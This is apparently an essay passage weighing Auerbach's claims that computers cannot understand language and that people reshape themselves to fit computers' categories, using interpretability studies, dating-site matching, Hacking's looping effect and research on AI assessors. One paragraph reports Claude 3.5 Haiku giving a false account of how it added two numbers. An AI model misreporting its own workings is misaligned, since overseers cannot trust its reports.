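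He also quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, writing about colours. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek. The example is weaker than he needs, because Keller, unlike LaMDA, had presumably touched a baby's cheek.

Some of this dispute can be tested. Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender could answer that the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's letters to learn from. If so, the octopus failed because it had too little text, but the argument was supposed to hold for any amount of text.

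Researchers can also look inside a model. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small model to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers to flip a piece, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position. So predicting form can produce a representation of what the form is about, which counts against the idea that a predictor can only ever learn form. Othello is a simple case, though, because the moves determine the board completely, which text can't do for the world. Many current models also learn from images, so an argument about text alone doesn't fully apply to them.

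This kind of evidence mostly favours Agüera y Arcas's side, but it causes a problem for him too. A program could give LaMDA's answers about the bottle and the violin by looking them up in a huge list of prepared replies. A conversation might never reveal the list, but inspecting the program would. "Fake understanding" can therefore be a falsifiable charge, if it is about how the program gets its answers.

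If understanding requires an intention to communicate, or a felt experience of breakage, test scores and a model's internal numbers won't settle whether machines understand until people agree on what would count as evidence of that intention or experience. Auerbach's forecast doesn't depend on whether machines understand in Bender's sense. His reason for it no longer holds if a machine can deal competently with ordinary speech.

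### Auerbach and the number five

Auerbach's own view has changed since 2012, though less than computers have. In *The Quick Time Event*, a 2014 essay about video games in The White Review, he wrote that Google might be able to give the year Obama was born, but not which term he was in. He thought that designers who wanted human-like characters would have to code every possibility by hand, because a computer certainly couldn't think like a human. He called software that generated meaningful plot and dialogue "a distant dream for the foreseeable future".

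By the time of *Bitwise* (2018), Auerbach had noticed that his essay left out machine learning. In an interview with Penguin Random House, he distinguished ordinary algorithms, for which a programmer must specify every ability, from learning networks, which adjust themselves through feedback and often can't be fully explained. He found children far more mysterious and advanced than any such network, but called machine learning "one step toward closing the gap between humans and computers".

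The distant dream came true within nine years. In spring 2023 Auerbach told The Free Press that a friend had asked ChatGPT for a joke about Ovid's *Metamorphoses* in the style of the comedian Richard Pryor. He read it out and thought it was pretty good. He also said that nothing without emotions, intentions and mental states had ever used language at this level, which more or less abandons the essay's opening claim. But he maintained that ChatGPT "doesn't understand what it's saying". He had got it to produce the claim that five is not a prime number, and he said it tended to fail when asked for explanations, such as why something is funny.

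The answer about five was a real failure, and a strange one for a program that could write the joke. But Auerbach had gone looking for it, and said he knew "where to poke". The example therefore shows that someone could push ChatGPT into nonsense, but not that it had no grasp of primes.

Auerbach's example of ChatGPT's babbling no longer holds as evidence about machines in general. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in eleven days under one researcher. A checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, so it would reject babbling, which was Auerbach's word for ChatGPT's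 answer. Bender could defend her own argument, though not Auerbach's example, by replying that a formal proof is the one kind of text in which only form matters.

Auerbach's point about explanation was doubtful even in 2023. *PaLM* (2022) had already given examples of a Google model explaining jokes, though Chowdhery and colleagues chose the examples themselves. The version of o1 that Beguš and colleagues tested could explain why a sentence had two readings, the sort of second-order thinking Auerbach found missing.

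A better version of his complaint is that a model's account of its own working may be untrue. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Agüera y Arcas points out that people's accounts of their own thinking are also simplified, sometimes invented, and put together afterwards. The model's false account of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that it can't add.

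## Do people reshape themselves to fit computers' categories?

Auerbach could be right that people will come to see themselves through computers' categories even if he is wrong about machines. His examples come from Wikipedia, Amazon, Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, all popular in 2012.

### From the form to the self

On Wikipedia, volunteers assign categories to each article. VQR's *The Vicissitudes of Categorization* discusses the page of the poet W. H. Auden, which is listed under more than 2,000 people born in 1907, about 1,000 Guggenheim Fellows, and several groups of gay and LGBT writers. It asks whether this treats sexual orientation as a box on a form. On Amazon, manufacturers supply the product data and customers add to it with every search and purchase, according to *Thoughts on The Stupidity of Computers*. Facebook users fill in fields about themselves, and OkCupid users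 answer questions, some written by other users.

OkCupid shows most clearly how a form can change what people say. Each user answers a question, marks the answers they would accept from a partner, and rates how much the question matters. Christian Rudder, one of the founders, explained the arithmetic in a 2013 TED-Ed lesson. A question is worth 1 point if it is a little important, 10 if it is somewhat important and 50 if it is very important, and the match is:

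match = √(share of A's points that B earns × share of B's points that A earns)

Suppose Asha rates smoking as very important (50 points) and horror films as a little important (1 point). Ben gives the answer she wants only on smoking, so he earns 50 of her 51 points, or 98 per cent. Ben rates horror films as somewhat important (10 points) and smoking as a little important (1 point). Asha also gives the answer he wants only on smoking, so she earns 1 of his 11 points, or 9 per cent. Their match is √(0.98 × 0.09), or about 30 per cent.

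A question that everyone answers the same way can't help Asha choose between Ben and anyone else. According to Rhizome, a digital art organisation, users understand this and favour the questions that divide people most sharply. So profiles fill up with whatever people disagree about. Asha's may never mention that she is kind, because hardly anyone asks for an unkind partner.

This is a mild kind of accommodation, since Asha need not believe that her views on horror films are the core of her being. Auerbach argues that a form's categories can come to shape how people see themselves because sites copy them from one another. Once a category has spread, nobody can see who chose it or why, and people may take such categories for "not just a model of reality, but reality itself", a phrase that *I'm with stupid* quotes.

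Something like this happened on Wikipedia a year after the essay. In April 2013 the novelist Amanda Filipacchi noticed that editors were moving women out of the category for American novelists and into one for American women novelists. A reader who trusted the main list would have concluded that American novelists were mostly men. Rather than conform to the new category, Filipacchi complained in the *New York Times*, and the editors argued about it at length. The episode supports Auerbach's claim about reification, that people come to treat categories as real, but it counts against his claim that people conform to them.

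### "There is no shelf"

The writer Clay Shirky had expected the web to do nearly the opposite. In *Ontology is Overrated* (2005), he argued that libraries need fixed hierarchies because a book can only be in one place, whereas a link can be in any number of places, so on the web "there is no shelf". Yahoo had still given each category one proper place. Its Entertainment page listed Books and Literature with an @ sign to tell visitors that the category really belonged under Humanities.

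Shirky preferred tags, the labels that users of the bookmarking site Delicious made up for their own links. He thought that merging "movies", "film" and "cinema", as a librarian might want to, would lose information, because people who say "movies" don't want to spend time with people who say "cinema". He also pointed out that "queer" was missing from the top level of almost every official scheme, but anybody could use it as a tag.

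Shirky was right about finding documents, where search had largely beaten Yahoo's directory. Auerbach was more interested in descriptions of people, where fixed categories returned. Shirky's analysis helps to explain why. Fixed categories work, he says, when the things to be sorted are restricted and somebody has the authority to settle disputes. The open web meets neither condition, but Facebook meets both because it designs the form that every user fills in. Fixed categories also help Facebook sell advertising, since a jeweller who wants to reach engaged women in Leeds can do little with a relationship field where users write whatever they like.

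Shirky and Auerbach also disagree about whether naming a thing can change it. Shirky calls the idea that it can "voodoo categorization". An SUV is a truck in America because the government says so, but he thinks that when nobody can enforce a category, naming changes neither the world nor anyone's mind. Auerbach thinks people will change their minds about themselves even if nobody forces them to.

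### The looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how naming people changes them. Unlike an SUV classified as a truck, a person can learn of a diagnosis and act on it. Hacking called the result a *looping effect*, in which the classification changes people and their changed behaviour then alters the classification. His best-known case is multiple personality. In *Making Up People* (2006), he describes how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, in patients with two or three personalities. Within a decade, the average was 17 personalities, and psychiatrists had come to expect such high numbers.

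The case is awkward for Shirky because he cites the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American psychiatrists' handbook, as an example of a classification that works, and the DSM listed multiple personality from 1980. Even when trained experts apply a category consistently, they may change the people in it.

Hacking's account also suggests that Auerbach needs to show that people who know, or think they know, how they are being classified behave differently from similar people who don't. He also needs to show that they keep doing so when nobody is scoring them. Otherwise they are only performing, as people do at job interviews, and their selves have not been flattened.

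Auerbach returned to classification in *Bitwise* (2018), where his examples include the DSM, the Myers-Briggs personality test and Facebook's gender options. In the DSM, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations that qualify, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. Myers-Briggs sorts people into 16 types by giving them one of two letters on each of four scales. Someone just on the introverted side of the middle gets the same "I" as someone strongly introverted, and may get an "E" if they retake the test.

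Facebook's gender options are the most interesting example, because Facebook changed the categories its users saw. In 2014 it offered American users more than fifty alternatives to "male" and "female", and in 2015 it let them type their own. This change to the form looks like Hacking's loop rather than people conforming to a fixed scheme. But Rena Bivens, in *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed* (2017), found that the underlying database still worked with male, female and undefined, so the classification that mattered to advertisers stayed much the same.

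### Old news, and other objections

Stanley argues that bureaucracies sorted people long before computers did. He adds the example of clocks, which factories used to impose a "time discipline" that much of the rural world still lacked. People there might arrange to meet when the sun is at a certain place in the sky. Stanley also raises the usual reply to his own argument, that computers may extend this kind of order to friendship and people's sense of who they are, which factory clocks did not reach.

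The example of clocks weakens Auerbach's argument more than Stanley noticed. Clocks, factories and census forms spread over much the same centuries in which Auerbach thinks the self expanded, so being counted and scheduled evidently didn't make people simpler then. He needs to explain why computers would, and the best explanation available is that they reach into private life.

Tom Lord, commenting under the same blog post that quoted the essay, made a similar complaint, drawing on Michel Foucault, the French historian of institutions. Lord argued that religion, schooling and demographic statistics had all created categories that people measured themselves against. This is a good objection to Auerbach's originality, but it makes his forecast more plausible, because if school examinations changed how pupils saw themselves, a profile might do so too.

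Lord also denied that anyone could be "fooled" into taking a category for reality, because categories are real. In his invented example, Amazon really does classify him as someone who recently bought talcum powder, and he really did buy it. That is true, but a man can really be on a list of security risks and still be harmless. Reification is the step from "he is listed as a security risk" to "he is a security risk", and people take that step all the time.

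A commenter in the thread that mgunes started saw people choosing among competing schemes, at least in education. That freedom helps them less when someone else does the sorting, as when an employer filters applications by degree. Still, a person who has compared several schemes knows that none of them is simply the way things are. Auerbach hoped for that awareness in his March 2012 reply to the programmer, since he thought classification itself was there to stay.

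### Can computers invent categories?

Auerbach's explanation of why the categories don't change depends on his claim that computers "do not invent new categories". This was too strong even in 2012. Since the 1960s, programmers had used a method called k-means to sort unlabelled items into groups. The programmer chooses the number of groups. The computer then assigns each item to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its items, and repeats until nothing changes.

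In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues examined which categories language models had learned from text without being given lists of their members. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had judged, for instance, how good an example of furniture a chair is. They used k-means to group the words for these items by the numbers that represent them inside more than 40 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best average match between the models' groups and the human categories was about 0.55.

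The match was much worse within each category. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, but most models' correlation with such judgements was below 0.2. In this respect a model's concept of a bird is like a tick-box that a robin and a penguin fill equally well. Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because they needed access to the models' internal numbers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) did include current closed models, and compared what people and 21 models anchor abstract concepts in. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, against about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably closer.

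Two other studies bear on whether a model has categories of its own. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed a small model, GPT-2, through its training and found that it treated words as members of a class before it learned how individual words behave. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes experiments in which models could explain newly coined words, including some for concepts with no direct English equivalent.

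None of this is quite invention, since a model may group things differently from people because it is wrong, and explaining a new word is easier than noticing that one is needed. A better test is whether a computer has ever formed a useful category that people lacked. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, has done so. In a paper on concept discovery in AlphaZero (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the program's internals for concepts missing from human games. They showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then solved more puzzles of the same kind. Auerbach's claim is therefore false. The grandmasters did adjust to a computer's category, but their view of chess became richer rather than flatter.

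### Performing for an algorithm

A machine that forms its own categories can also sort people without asking them to fill anything in. Stanley thought this was the more likely danger. He expected data mining to compare everyone's smallest actions with those of millions of others and judge people unpredictably, turning them into "quivering, neurotic beings". If he is right, it seems people couldn't reshape themselves in the way Auerbach describes, because they wouldn't be able to see the categories they were meant to fit.

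But people can guess that an algorithm is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. The company hadn't told them who or what was judging them, but most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more (a correlation of 0.12).

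The experiments give better evidence because they assign the assessor at random. There were 12 studies, with 13,342 participants. In one, people described how they approach tasks, on a scale where 7 is the most analytical. Those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor 5.60, and those who expected an AI 5.85. The shift for a human was about two-fifths as large as the shift for an AI, which puts a rough number on Stanley's point about bureaucracies. With a cut-off of 6, which the researchers chose as an illustration, 27 per cent of participants would have got the job only if an AI assessed them.

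Later studies asked participants to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Participants had a real incentive to do well, because the best performers would win a place in a research pool. The sum of the analytical attributes' ranks can range from 10, if all four come first, to 26, if all four come last. Some participants first wrote about why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, or why it might be able to judge emotion and intuition.

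| What participants expected | Median, study with 2,321 people | Median, study with 2,370 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human assessor | 20 | 20 |
| An algorithm | 18 | 19 |
| An algorithm, after writing why they might be wrong about it | 20 | – |
| An algorithm, after writing why it might judge intuition | – | 21 |

The effects are small. Participants were conforming to a belief much like Auerbach's, that a computer can deal with logic but not with the rest of a person. When they doubted that belief, they stopped presenting themselves as more analytical. This supports his view that people simplify themselves *because* they think the computer can't meet them in their world. The results also give some support to his remedy, since a short writing exercise was enough to weaken that belief.

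The last row of the table fits Auerbach's argument less well. People who believed that the algorithm might value intuition presented themselves as more intuitive to it than to a human. If a computer is cleverer, or people think it is, they may emphasize different traits but still adjust how they present themselves to it.

It is doubtful that any of this changes people themselves. Some participants came back after at least four days, and those who had moved from an AI assessor to a human one described themselves as less analytical than before. They had apparently been adjusting their descriptions to suit the assessor. A person who does this for every application over twenty years might come to believe the description, but Goergen and colleagues leave such long-term effects to future research.

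### Drifting towards the model's style

Language models can make people more alike without giving them a category to conform to. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short pieces in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some of them got suggestions from GPT-4o. When they paused for a tenth of a second, the program fetched a few words and showed them in grey, and they could accept the words with the Tab key or ignore them by typing on.

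With the suggestions, the Indians wrote more like Americans. They chose more Western subjects and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort. The paper opens with a cartoon of a user who wants to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan, is offered Sylvester Stallone, and settles for him.

The writers in this experiment didn't have to select the category "American", and they may not have known that their style was changing. Goergen's applicants deliberately changed how they described themselves to meet a standard they had in mind. Auerbach predicted this deliberate kind of change, in which people see themselves in the categories and try to fit them. But people can also drift toward a category without seeing themselves in it, just by accepting a convenient default. This drift is harder to notice, and making classifications visible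 won't prevent it.

How deep the drift goes is another matter. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many such programs need a *seed*, a number that starts the random-number generator so that others can repeat the result. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the submissions with a seed used 42. The share had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release, and grew by about 1.2 a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the later rate, but in the regression that is the amount added to the earlier one.)

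Burtch then compared whole programs in two ways. Rarity-weighted word counts, which search engines also use, showed the code becoming more alike. A model that places programs close together when they take the same approach, even if their variable names differ, showed no significant change. Variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data converged, but the choice of machine-learning method did not. In contests with more AI-written code, programs were also slightly more alike in approach, but this association was about half as strong as the one for wording.

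Burtch attributes this to what people delegate. Contestants tell the assistant which method to use but don't mention the seed, so they keep their own methods and end up with the same seed. Kaggle also rewards people for beating one another, which gives them a reason to differ that someone writing a leave request doesn't have.

People's opinions may change more easily than their methods. *Technohybridism* (2026), which surveys this research, cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. The model shifted both their arguments and the attitudes they reported afterwards. This is closer to a change in the self than anything in the studies of style, although *Technohybridism* notes that most such work covers single sessions or limited samples.

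Burtch's explanation suggests that a longer-lasting effect may appear when people use models to describe themselves. People who fill in a dating profile by hand have to fit into its boxes, but they still decide what to put in them. If they instead give a model their age, job and liking for dogs and ask it to write the rest, they delegate most of the self-description, and many other people with dogs will get much the same paragraph.
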